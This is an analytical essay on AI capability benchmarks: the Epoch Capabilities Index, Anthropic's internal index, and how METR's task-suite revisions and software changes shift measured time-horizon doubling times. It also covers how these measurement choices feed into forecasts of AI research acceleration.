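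The index began with 38 benchmarks and now has more than fifty, according to Globaia. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this is above the trend for reasoning AIs but is only one data point. They also report that switching to the Bayesian method moved scores by only about 1 point on average for AIs stronger than GPT-4. This suggests that the choice of statistical method has little effect on those scores, but both versions use much the same benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't test how much the selection of benchmarks matters.

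### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic has its own version of the index, which includes scores for unreleased AIs. METR analysed it while investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Globaia gives the rates as about 15 points a year before that date and 29 since. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method adds at least as much uncertainty as the sampling error in the main estimate.

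The ratio also depends on which AIs are included. When METR included other developers' AIs, it fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, in which case part of its later growth was catching up. Or other developers may have tuned their earlier AIs more closely to the benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is too low.

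Epoch AI's public scores show a similar difference. The table gives growth in index points per year, calculated from the first and last model in each period. Both rows start with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's best model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 147, and the best overall was GPT-5 Pro, at 150.

| Best AI | Early 2024 to autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 to June 2026 | Autumn 2025 to November 2026 |
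|---|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic | 13 | 22 (1.7 times as fast) | 24 (1.9 times) |
| From any developer | 15 | 18 (1.2 times) | 22 (1.5 times) |

The last column may overstate recent growth because it ends with Claude Fable 5.2's record, and it combines scores from before and after the change of method. Even so, the public benchmarks give ratios close to METR's 1.9 and 1.4, so unusual internal tests are unlikely to have produced the whole acceleration. The table doesn't show which explanation of the gap is right, because GPT-5 Pro's 3-point lead in autumn 2025 could have come from greater capability or closer tuning to the benchmarks.

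Anthropic has disclosed less than Epoch AI about the tests in its index. An online note, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, says that Anthropic's index combines internal and external benchmarks using Ho and colleagues' approach. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of how it differs from Epoch AI's index. His best guess is that Anthropic's has more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of the recent progress on Epoch AI's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

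Outsiders can't refit the index without the scores on the internal tests, so they can't measure how much new or replaced tests contributed to the acceleration. But they can use the published rates to calculate how much a linking error of a given size would change the ratio. If new tests had gradually pushed the newest AIs' scores 4 points too high over the year, the true growth would be 25 points and the true ratio would be 1.7. For the true ratio to be 1.4, the error would have to reach 8 points.

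EconoTimes also reports that METR cautioned that overfitting to the benchmarks could have raised the estimate. An internal benchmark is harder for other companies to train on, but Anthropic's own researchers may use it to decide which changes to keep. Its scores can then rise faster than ability on similar tasks, even if no AI trains on the questions.

Anthropic could address part of this without revealing any questions by publishing the growth rate on only the tests that were in the index before October 2025. If the ratio stayed near 1.9, new tests could not be the cause. A lower ratio would be harder to interpret, because the newest AIs may have saturated the older tests.

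## What happened when METR revised its tasks

In January 2026 METR replaced its March 2025 task suite (TH1) with an expanded one (TH1.1) and tested some of the same AIs on both. The AIs had not changed, so any difference between an AI's two horizons comes from how METR measured them. The revision is therefore a rare chance to see how much the growth rate depends on the tasks.

### What METR changed

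METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Of the altered tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human time and 13 got both. That leaves 102 tasks in their original form, fewer than half of the new suite.

The added tasks all came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks too late for the original paper. METR generally altered or removed a task because its description was confusing, its scoring program had errors, or an AI could easily cheat on it. These changes can affect the trend in different ways. Clarifying a description should help strong AIs most, since a weak AI would probably fail the task anyway. Closing a loophole lowers the scores of AIs that had used it, unless METR had already marked those attempts as failures. Revising the time a task takes humans doesn't change any AI's result, but it changes the task length assigned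 to that result.

METR also more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. This narrowed the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, lowering its upper limit from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had human completion times for six of the 14 long tasks in the old suite and only five of the 31 in the new one. The interval treats all these task lengths as exact, so it exaggerates how much precision METR gained.

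### Faster growth from the same AIs

For AIs released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days with TH1 to 131 days with TH1.1. For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. METR describes the first change as 20% more rapid progress. More exactly, the doubling time is 21% shorter, so the growth rate is 26% higher.

METR's comparison gives both horizons for seven AIs. The last column of the table converts each change into doublings.

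| AI | Released | TH1 horizon | TH1.1 horizon | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | +0.10 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 min | 101 min | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | +0.63 |
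| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | +0.15 |

The first GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 877 days apart. Between them, the horizon doubled once every 188 days under TH1 (4.68 doublings) and once every 148 days under TH1.1 (5.93 doublings). The 21% drop in doubling time matches the change in METR's fitted trend. If both models' horizons had risen by 55%, as GPT-5's did, the doubling time would have stayed at 188 days.

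A line through all seven AIs gives a similar result. Its slope is 2.10 doublings a year with TH1 and 2.65 with TH1.1, so the doubling time falls from 174 days to 138. The difference of 0.55 is the covariance of the changes with release date, divided by the variance of the release dates.

The geometric mean of the seven horizons fell by only 4%, because the rises and falls nearly cancelled out, but the growth rate rose by 26%. The revision did not make the suite easier or harder for every AI, whereas Kwa and colleagues had expected an unusually easy set of tasks to raise all the horizons together.

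The revision made recent progress look faster mainly by lowering the time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions, the earliest of the seven AIs. Updating only those two horizons cuts the doubling time for the seven from 174 days to 146, while updating only the five AIs from 2025 cuts it to 163. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the first and last of those five, the doubling time hardly changes (115 days with TH1 and 113 with TH1.1).

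The changes in the horizons reflect fairly modest changes in success rates. With b = 1, the first GPT-4's predicted success rate on 5.4-minute tasks fell from 50% to 39%, while GPT-5's on 138-minute tasks rose from 50% to 61%. These two shifts of 11 percentage points were enough to shorten the doubling time by 40 days.

### Could it be chance?

METR's 95% confidence intervals for the doubling time since 2023 are 129 to 211 days with TH1 and 107 to 161 days with TH1.1. The intervals overlap a lot, and the new estimate of 131 days lies just inside the old interval. If the two suites had no tasks in common, chance alone would produce a gap between the two estimates at least this large about 15% of the time.

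But the suites share tasks, as METR points out, so their errors should be similar and the two estimates should be closer together. If the 102 unaltered tasks give the errors a correlation of 0.5, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. The calculation is rough because it ignores task families and differences in which AIs METR tested, but it suggests that the new tasks really differ from the old ones.

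METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It attributes this to changing the tasks "without having a rigid selection criteria". METR had published general principles for choosing tasks, but these did not determine which tasks belonged in the suite.

METR believes the new suite is better overall and worth the change in what it measures. That may well be right, but without a stated target distribution, nobody can tell whether the 131-day figure corrects the 165-day figure or measures something different.

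The revision changed the recent doubling time by 21%, even though nearly half of the new suite's tasks were unaltered. Every variant of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. These results fit Barry's judgement, in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), that the choice of tasks matters more than reasonable choices in the analysis.

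### The long trend that stayed at 196 days

METR's doubling time for 2019 to 2025 was 196 days both before and after the revision. METR did not test any AI from before 2023 on the new suite, so its revised trend joins the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new estimates for later AIs. The matching figures are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the long-run trend doesn't depend on the tasks.

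Reusing the old estimates is probably harmless for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both failed every task longer than a minute, and more failures on long tasks would barely affect success curves that already predict failure there. GPT-3.5's horizon is less certain. But because METR held all three horizons fixed, the stability of the long trend doesn't show how those horizons would have changed.

The length of the series also limits the revision's effect on the trend. GPT-2 came out four years before GPT-4, so the GPT-4 versions fall near the middle of the date range, where errors have little effect on the slope. Adding the three early AIs to the seven in the table, with the early AIs' horizons unchanged, reduces the revision's effect on the slope to about a tenth of its size. By that calculation, a doubling time of 196 days would shorten by about 6 days. METR's own figure did not shorten, perhaps because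 its two trends include different AIs.

The shape of the long trend did change. METR says that the revised data look slightly less linear. Lowering GPT-4's horizon while leaving GPT-2's alone makes growth before GPT-4 slower as well as making growth after it faster:

| Period | Doubling time with TH1 | Doubling time with TH1.1 for GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to the first GPT-4 | About 203 days | About 222 days |
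| The first GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 188 days | 148 days |
| Growth rate in the second period relative to the first | 1.08 | 1.50 |

Progress between these AIs was almost steady with the old tasks, but with the new ones it was 50% faster after GPT-4 than before it. Two-point comparisons are crude, and METR's interval for the first GPT-4's horizon is wide (1.6 to 6.9 minutes with TH1.1). A change of less than two minutes in that one horizon from 2023 helps explain much of the apparent acceleration, even though the average rate over the six years hardly changes.

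### Separating the tasks from the software

METR changed its testing software at the same time as its tasks. It moved from Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The switch can affect results because the two frameworks come with different prompts and tools for the AI.

To check, METR ran five AIs on the old tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect. The horizon with Inspect was 35% shorter for GPT-4o, 17% shorter for o3 and 7% shorter for Opus 4.5, but 5% longer for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 34% longer for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When METR compared the scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold happened to suit them. Scores differed significantly between the systems on only three tasks.

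METR also ran three AIs on the new tasks with both systems. Together, the two experiments show the effect of changing only the tasks, only the software, or both. The bottom row gives the doubling time between GPT-4o and o3, which were released 338 days apart.

| AI | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
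| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |
| Doubling time, GPT-4o to o3 | 101 days | 91 days | 79 days | 74 days |

Changing only the tasks shortens the doubling time from 101 days to 79, while changing only the software shortens it to 91. Together, the two changes add 1.2 doublings between GPT-4o and o3, about three quarters of them from the tasks. METR also concludes that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes in horizons, but for this pair the share is large enough to matter. The split is approximate because METR rounded GPT-4o's horizons on the new tasks to whole minutes.

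The first GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. Apart from chance differences between runs, this fall must come from the tasks, because METR still used Vivaria when it tested the model on the new tasks, just before the model became unavailable. GPT-5's rise could in principle come from either the tasks or the software, since METR's comparison of the two software systems did not include GPT-5.

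The comparison doesn't separate the effect of adding tasks from the effects of repairing and removing them. METR has published the data for both suites, so an analyst could investigate further by fitting the trend in stages. The first stage would use the 102 unaltered tasks, where only the software and chance can change an AI's results. Including the 53 altered tasks would show the effect of the repairs, and including the 73 new tasks would show the effect of the additions. The order of the stages could affect the answer, because a repair may matter less in a larger suite.

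Even this would not show why the new tasks favour stronger AIs. METR may have overestimated the lengths of the new long tasks, most of which no person has completed under timed conditions, and that would raise the horizons of recent AIs. But Opus 4.5's horizon depends on those tasks more than GPT-5's does, and it rose by only 11%, against 55% for GPT-5. Overestimated lengths also cannot explain why GPT-4's horizon fell. The new short tasks may be harder for an AI than old ones of the same length, and comparing GPT-4's success rates on both could test this.

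### Which AIs METR tested again

METR had TH1 horizons for 33 AIs and measured 14 of them with TH1.1. Some of the others were no longer available, and the oldest would have needed major changes to their scaffolds. METR also left out AIs that had been far behind the best when they came out, because they were unlikely to affect the trend.

These omissions did not cause the faster growth. For the seven AIs in METR's comparison, which are the same in both suites, the doubling time still falls by 21%. Restricting the old data to those seven AIs slightly lengthens the TH1 doubling time, from 165 days to 174, which makes growth look slower.

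Leaving out the weaker AIs carries a small risk, because which AIs are best depends on the test. In TH1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes, below GPT-5's 138. When METR ran Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks with Inspect, its horizon was 164 minutes. An AI that METR left out because of an unlucky TH1 result might have been among the best on the new suite, and nobody would find out without testing it again.

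METR's choice of new AIs to test is not systematic either. It prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks from autonomous AI, and sometimes tests an AI to answer a research question or out of curiosity. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable AIs.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The two GPT-4 versions are also in the part of the scale where a time horizon is hardest to interpret. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on TH1.1's 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AIs by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time:

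log odds of success = a − βf(log₂ t)

Here a is the AI's ability, t is the human time, and f is a curve that converts human time into difficulty. The curve can bend but never falls, and f and the slope β are the same for every AI. If f is a straight line, this becomes METR's success curve with a shared slope.

Barry had already tried flexible curves, but he fitted a separate one for each AI, and they predicted no better than the simpler method. Sharing one curve lets all 26 AIs contribute to its shape. Nguyen and Fithian also fitted their fuller model, which estimates a separate difficulty for each task.

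They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each method on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. They measured the errors in four ways, each with three ways of weighting the tasks, and both of their methods beat the straight line on all 12 measures. The improvement came largely from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

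The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so equal ratios on METR's chart can represent unequal improvements. If going from two-minute to 30-minute tasks adds only as much difficulty as half a doubling of human time does elsewhere, and b = 1 elsewhere, then an AI with a two-minute horizon solves 50% of two-minute tasks and 41% of 30-minute tasks. An AI with a 30-minute horizon solves 59% and 50%. The second AI's horizon is 15 times as long, but its success rate is only nine percentage points higher at either length.

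The next fifteenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 7.5 hours, requires far more progress. An AI with a 30-minute horizon has to go from solving 6% of 7.5-hour tasks to solving 50%. METR's chart shows both increases as the same distance.

The flat stretch could mean that the difficulty of these tasks is hard to predict, or that the time humans take is the wrong predictor. Either way, METR's trend since 2023 starts in this stretch, with GPT-4, so a doubling time measured from a 4-minute horizon is less reliable than one measured from a one-hour horizon.

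More reassuringly, the same analysis found that the abilities from Nguyen and Fithian's fuller method explained 99.6% of the variation in METR's log horizons after a single straight-line adjustment to METR's scale. METR's figures matched these abilities more closely than they matched the time horizons from that method. This is possible because each AI's ability depends on its results across the whole suite, and most of the scale is nearly straight.

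METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast ability has grown, even where its horizons are wrong in terms of human time. If so, a rise from 4 to 15 minutes reflects a substantial gain in ability, but 4 and 15 minutes are not reliable estimates of the task lengths at which those AIs succeed half the time. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting ability itself when the conversion to human time is in doubt. The chart would then lose its convenient unit, and the choice of tasks would still affect the result.

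### The longer tasks of November 2026

By February 2026, even the enlarged TH1.1 suite was nearly saturated, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In November Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite (TH2) with harder tasks. Public AIs reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, and the doubling time was 3.6 months.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the new suite includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original, and that most of the new suite's human times are estimates. He also says that the best AIs can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. With b = 1, an AI with a 27-hour horizon would complete 40% of 40-hour tasks, so his claim is consistent with a 27-hour horizon, though such an AI would fail most week-long tasks.

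A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than the 131 days METR found with TH1.1 for AIs since 2023 but longer than the 89 days it found for AIs since 2024. Progress seems to have sped up or slowed down depending on the comparison. Neither comparison is reliable evidence of a change in pace, because the tasks and periods differ and METR corrected its fitting procedure after publishing the TH1.1 figures.

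Combining individual horizons from the two suites is even riskier. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours with TH1.1. If the AI with the 27-hour horizon came out seven months later, in September, the horizon doubled only once every six months between the two releases, which would be a sharp slowdown if taken at face value.

It could also mean that Opus 4.6's horizon would be shorter on the new suite. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months and reached 27 hours in September, Opus 4.6's would have been about 7 hours. This is close to Barry's estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes, which corrects for noise in the task lengths. The match is weak evidence because it depends on an assumed release date and a single pair of AIs, but it shows that a difference between two suites' results can hide several months of progress. Measuring that difference requires testing the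 same AIs on both suites.

Estimated human times create more uncertainty here than in TH1.1, where 71% of tasks had measured times. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to 27 hours takes 4.8 doublings. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks are double the true times, and the times for one-hour tasks are correct, there were only 3.8 doublings, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months should be 4.6 months. If the estimates are half the true times, the doubling time should be 3.0 months.

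The new tasks also extend beyond 30 hours, where Nguyen and Fithian's curve stops and could bend again. If tasks of 20 to 80 hours were all about equally hard for AIs, a small gain in ability could raise the horizon from 20 to 80 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that rise should take more than seven months, but it might happen with a single new AI. If difficulty instead rose unusually steeply with task length, the horizon would seem to stall while AIs kept improving.

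Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, because a fit that assumes a straight line cannot show such a bend. The plot will be harder to interpret for tasks whose times are only estimated. If some tasks listed at 80 hours really take 20, and some listed at 20 hours really take 80, the two groups will look similarly difficult. A flat stretch in the plot could then come from errors in the estimates rather than from how AIs handle longer tasks.

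## What the distortions do to forecasts

Forecasters use METR's series to estimate when AIs will be able to complete much longer tasks. The calculation needs only the current horizon and the doubling time:

time to target = log₂(target / current horizon) × doubling time

In the November 2026 results from Kinniment and colleagues, the best public AIs reached 27 hours. A working month (167 hours) is 2.6 doublings from there, and a working year (2,000 hours) is 6.2. The table shows how long those doublings would take at four of METR's doubling times.

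| Doubling time | Tasks and AIs behind it | To a working month | To a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 months | TH1, AIs since 2019 | 17 months | 40 months |
| 5.4 months | TH1, AIs since 2023 | 14 months | 34 months |
| 4.3 months | TH1.1, AIs since 2023 | 11.3 months | 27 months |
| 3.6 months | TH2 | 9.5 months | 22 months |

The top two rows use the same tasks and differ only in the period they cover. Changing the period shortens the forecast wait for a working year by six months, so that difference can't come from a revision of the suite. It may reflect a real change of pace, but a fixed suite can also distort one period more than another, as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes probably does.

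The estimates of 5.4 and 4.3 months cover the same period but use different tasks. METR also changed its software and tested fewer AIs, but most of those seven months come from the choice of tasks.

The 4.3-month and 3.6-month doubling times come from different sets of tasks and different periods. The shorter one implies 19% faster growth, less than the 26% that METR's January revision added to measured growth without any change in the AIs. Task selection could therefore explain the whole difference, but so could faster progress.

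### Errors in the level and in the rate

A twofold error in the current horizon moves every date by one doubling time. If the true horizon is 13.5 hours, both targets are 3.6 months further away at the fastest rate in the table and 6.4 months at the slowest. In METR's note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa writes that using the ordinary average of human times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. If horizons rose by as much, every date would come about five weeks sooner at the fastest rate.

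An error in the doubling time matters more for distant targets. Raising the doubling time from 3.6 to 4.3 months delays the forecast date for tasks that take a working month by less than two months, and for tasks that take a working year by more than four.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of human times had modest effects on both time horizons and their doubling time. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, which would bring every forecast date forward by one to two months. No variant of the reanalysis could have changed the doubling time by more than 10%, and a change that large would move the forecast date for a working-year horizon by about two months.

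Task selection can cause both errors at once, because inflating the newest AI's horizon usually steepens the trend too. Suppose the measured horizon doubled every 3.6 months over 24 months and reached 27 hours, but the error grew steadily until the newest AI's measured horizon was twice its true horizon. The true horizon is then 13.5 hours, and the true doubling time is 4.2 months. On the corrected trend, AI would reach a horizon of one working month in 15 months instead of 9.5, and one working year in 31 months instead of 22. Correcting only the current horizon, and not the doubling time, would remove less than half of the error in the working-year forecast.

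The required reliability can matter more than any of these distortions. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time needs another 2.3 doublings to complete them 80% of the time. Even at the fastest rate, two forecasts that use the same data and target length can therefore differ by more than eight months because they require different reliability.

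### Why claims of acceleration are fragile

A claim that progress has sped up compares two growth rates, and the recent one is usually estimated from few AIs over a short period. Suppose five AIs are released evenly over 24 months, the true doubling time is 4 months, and each measured horizon has an independent error with a standard deviation of about half a doubling. The measured doubling time will usually fall between 3.3 and 5 months. If the same five AIs are released over 12 months, the range widens to 2.8 to 6.8 months.

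Comparing growth in two such years is even harder. Growth would have to be nearly 60% faster in the second year for the difference to be larger than these errors would often produce by chance.

A systematic error can distort the measured growth rate without creating an apparent acceleration, depending on when the error builds up. Suppose the true doubling time is 6 months, so the horizon doubles four times in 24 months. If an error adds a fifth doubling, spread evenly over that period, the measured doubling time is 4.8 months in both years. If the whole error builds up in the second year, the measured doubling time is 6 months in the first year and 4 months in the second, so progress seems to have sped up by half.

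Several known problems in METR's data mostly affect later AIs. The human completion times for most of the longest tasks are estimates, but few AIs' results depended on those tasks before late 2025. Noise in the task lengths also had little effect on the 50% horizons of AIs released before Claude Opus 4.5.

Even analysts who use the same suite can disagree about when progress sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But Kwa and colleagues had found 104 days for AIs released in 2024. The 2025 estimate is a speedup from the first 2024 figure but a slowdown from the second. So few AIs set records in a single year that the estimated doubling time probably depends on which ones the analyst starts and ends with.

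Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index has the same weakness. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph of it with different subsets of AIs, such as only the public ones or only those in the Opus family. dprkay thinks the data fit quite well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos AIs, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, compared with METR's main estimate of 1.9 times. A single jump makes all later forecast dates earlier by the same amount, while faster growth shifts more distant dates by more.

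Forecasters have nevertheless relied heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, by a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build their own successors, could be less than a year away.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predicted dates within days. It is best known for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AIs take over AI research during 2027. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company with this technology would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Three months earlier, the forecaster who expected it soonest had given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

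Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 (about 2^0.8). Under their own statistical model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

The choice of AIs could change this number a lot. When METR included other developers' AIs, the acceleration on the index fell from 1.9 to 1.4, and the same conversion turns 1.4 into a speed-up of only 1.3. METR had other evidence for its twofold estimate, so the lower figure isn't necessarily better. But METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check which fits best.

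The forecasts also depend on how one extrapolates from the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues' main model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up. A simpler extrapolation gives July or September 2027, and one based on how much faster Anthropic's staff say they work gives mid-2028.

### Faster-than-exponential forecasts

Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. Kwa accepts the argument that an AI able to do everything people can do would have no limit on its horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. The argument doesn't establish when that would happen. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

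The AI Futures model has a parameter called the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. According to Kwa, changing it can move the model's forecast for the first "automated coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data on its true value.

A much simpler calculation shows where this sensitivity comes from. If the next doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

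D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

When r is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take only D / (1 − r) months. With D = 3.6 months and r = 0.9, the horizon would become infinite in three years.

Revising the suite can change r. With METR's old tasks, the doubling time was 203 days between GPT-2 and the first GPT-4, then 188 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The midpoints of these periods are about 6.0 doublings apart, so each doubling took roughly 1.3% less time than the last. Using the revised tasks for GPT-4 and GPT-5 changes the doubling times to 222 and 148 days. The midpoints are then 6.3 doublings apart, and each doubling took 6.2% less time than the last. The table applies both values of r to the current time horizon of 27 hours, with a first doubling that takes 3.6 months.

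| Each doubling takes | To a working month | To a working year | To 100 working years | To an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same time | 9.5 months | 22 months | 46 months | Never |
| 1.3% less (old tasks) | 9.4 months | 22 months | 43 months | 23 years |
| 6.2% less (revised tasks) | 9.0 months | 19 months | 33 months | 5 years |
| 10% less | 8.7 months | 17 months | 27 months | 3 years |

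The revision barely changes the forecast date for a horizon of one working month, but it brings the date for an infinite horizon forward by 18 years. Three AIs are too few for a reliable forecast of this kind, and the AI Futures model is far more detailed. But any model that estimates r from the bend in the trend has the same problem, because a small error in the bend compounds with every doubling.

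Horizons could also grow faster than exponentially while ability rises at a steady rate. This could happen if difficulty levels off among tasks that take several weeks, as Nguyen and Fithian found it does among tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes. AI systems really would be able to do longer tasks, but the faster growth wouldn't be evidence that AI research was speeding up.

These distortions matter because forecasters trust the series. Witkin quotes the AI Futures Project as calling METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

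### How past forecasts turned out

The best-known forecast from the series is the date when AI will reach month-long tasks. Kwa says the 2025 paper extrapolated to 2030, and thinks the paper did well on this. If the AI with the 27-hour horizon came out in September 2026, the doubling times of 3.6 to 6.4 months put the date between mid-2027 and early 2028. The paper's date would then be two to three years too late.

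The same paper also contained a much faster trend. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025, the paper's main doubling time of 212 days predicts a horizon of 6.5 hours for September 2026, while its 104-day doubling time for AIs released in 2024 predicts 46 hours. The measured horizon was 27 hours, which is closer to the fast trend on a log scale. The new suite would have to overstate the horizon about fourfold for the slow trend to have been right. The January revision lengthened GPT-5's horizon by only 55%, so a similar change of suite would explain about a third of the slow trend's miss on that scale.

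In late 2025, when the longest measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, about a dozen METR staff answered an informal poll on how long it would be by the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. These answers imply a median of about 22 hours, well above the roughly 10 hours expected from a seven-month doubling time.

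The 27-hour result fits the poll well, but the staff were answering about a measure comparable to the one METR then used, and they thought there was a substantial chance that METR wouldn't have a comparable measure. If the new suite makes horizons 55% longer, as the January revision did for GPT-5, 27 hours is about 17 on the old scale and only just passes the lower mark. The new suite could also make horizons shorter. Extrapolating back from 27 hours gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 7 hours, compared with its published 12. If the tasks caused that difference, 27 hours would be about 46 on the old scale and would pass both marks.

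Cotra made two forecasts for the end of 2026. In January her median was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. By November the January forecast looked better, because going from 27 to 100 hours takes 1.9 doublings, or nearly seven months at the measured pace.

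Cotra had good reasons to revise her forecast, including evidence from software projects outside METR's suite. She also doubted that METR could build tasks to measure such long horizons. Her March guess was about the true horizon, so a low measurement on a new suite doesn't fully settle whether her guess was right. But the episode shows how one noisy estimate can mislead a forecaster.

Forecasts of very fast progress in 2025 did worse. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for such progress, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's measured horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. The revised suite later raised that to 3 hours 34 minutes, still 1.2 doublings short, so a third of the original shortfall depended on the tasks.

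AI 2027 also predicted faster growth in time horizons than occurred. A reply to tdo's post about GPT-5 noted that the scenario's faster-than-exponential line showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and Opus 4.6's was only about 70 minutes in February 2026. The AIs of November 2026 had an estimated 2.7 to 5.4 hours, so the real trend reached four hours most of a year late, if at all.

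Another reply pointed out that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best actual score was about 75%. Based on OpenAI's later audit, the sound tasks allow a score of at most 83.6%, so the forecast score was higher than the benchmark could properly measure.

Naam reports a much larger miss. For matching AIs, he found that the scenario's 80% horizons were 111 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times Google's. But METR-style estimates for the same AIs were 33 and 41 times the internal horizons, so the scenario was about three times too high relative to the series it extrapolated. The rest of the gap is the difference between horizons on benchmarks and on the companies' own work, and a perfect forecast of METR's series would have had the same gap. Naam's METR-style estimates are probably too high, so the scenario's own error may be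 more than threefold.

Lifland and colleagues now put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on the pace of research. The world can be ahead of AI 2027 on one measure and behind it on another because the scenario predicts time horizons and research speed-up separately. The research comparison depends on METR's estimate for Anthropic.

### Is the fast trend an artifact?

The recent speed-up would disappear if the measured horizon were 3.5 times too long, an error of 1.8 doublings. If the true horizon had kept doubling every 6.4 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have reached 7.7 hours by September 2026, rather than the measured 27 hours.

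Errors of the size found in METR's earlier data could add up to about 2.2 doublings in a model's measured time horizon. The January revision lengthened GPT-5's measured horizon by 0.6 doublings, and noise in task lengths may have lengthened Opus 4.6's by about the same amount. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks are twice the true times, that adds one more doubling. Faisal reports that most human times in the new suite are estimates, so a shared error is a serious possibility.

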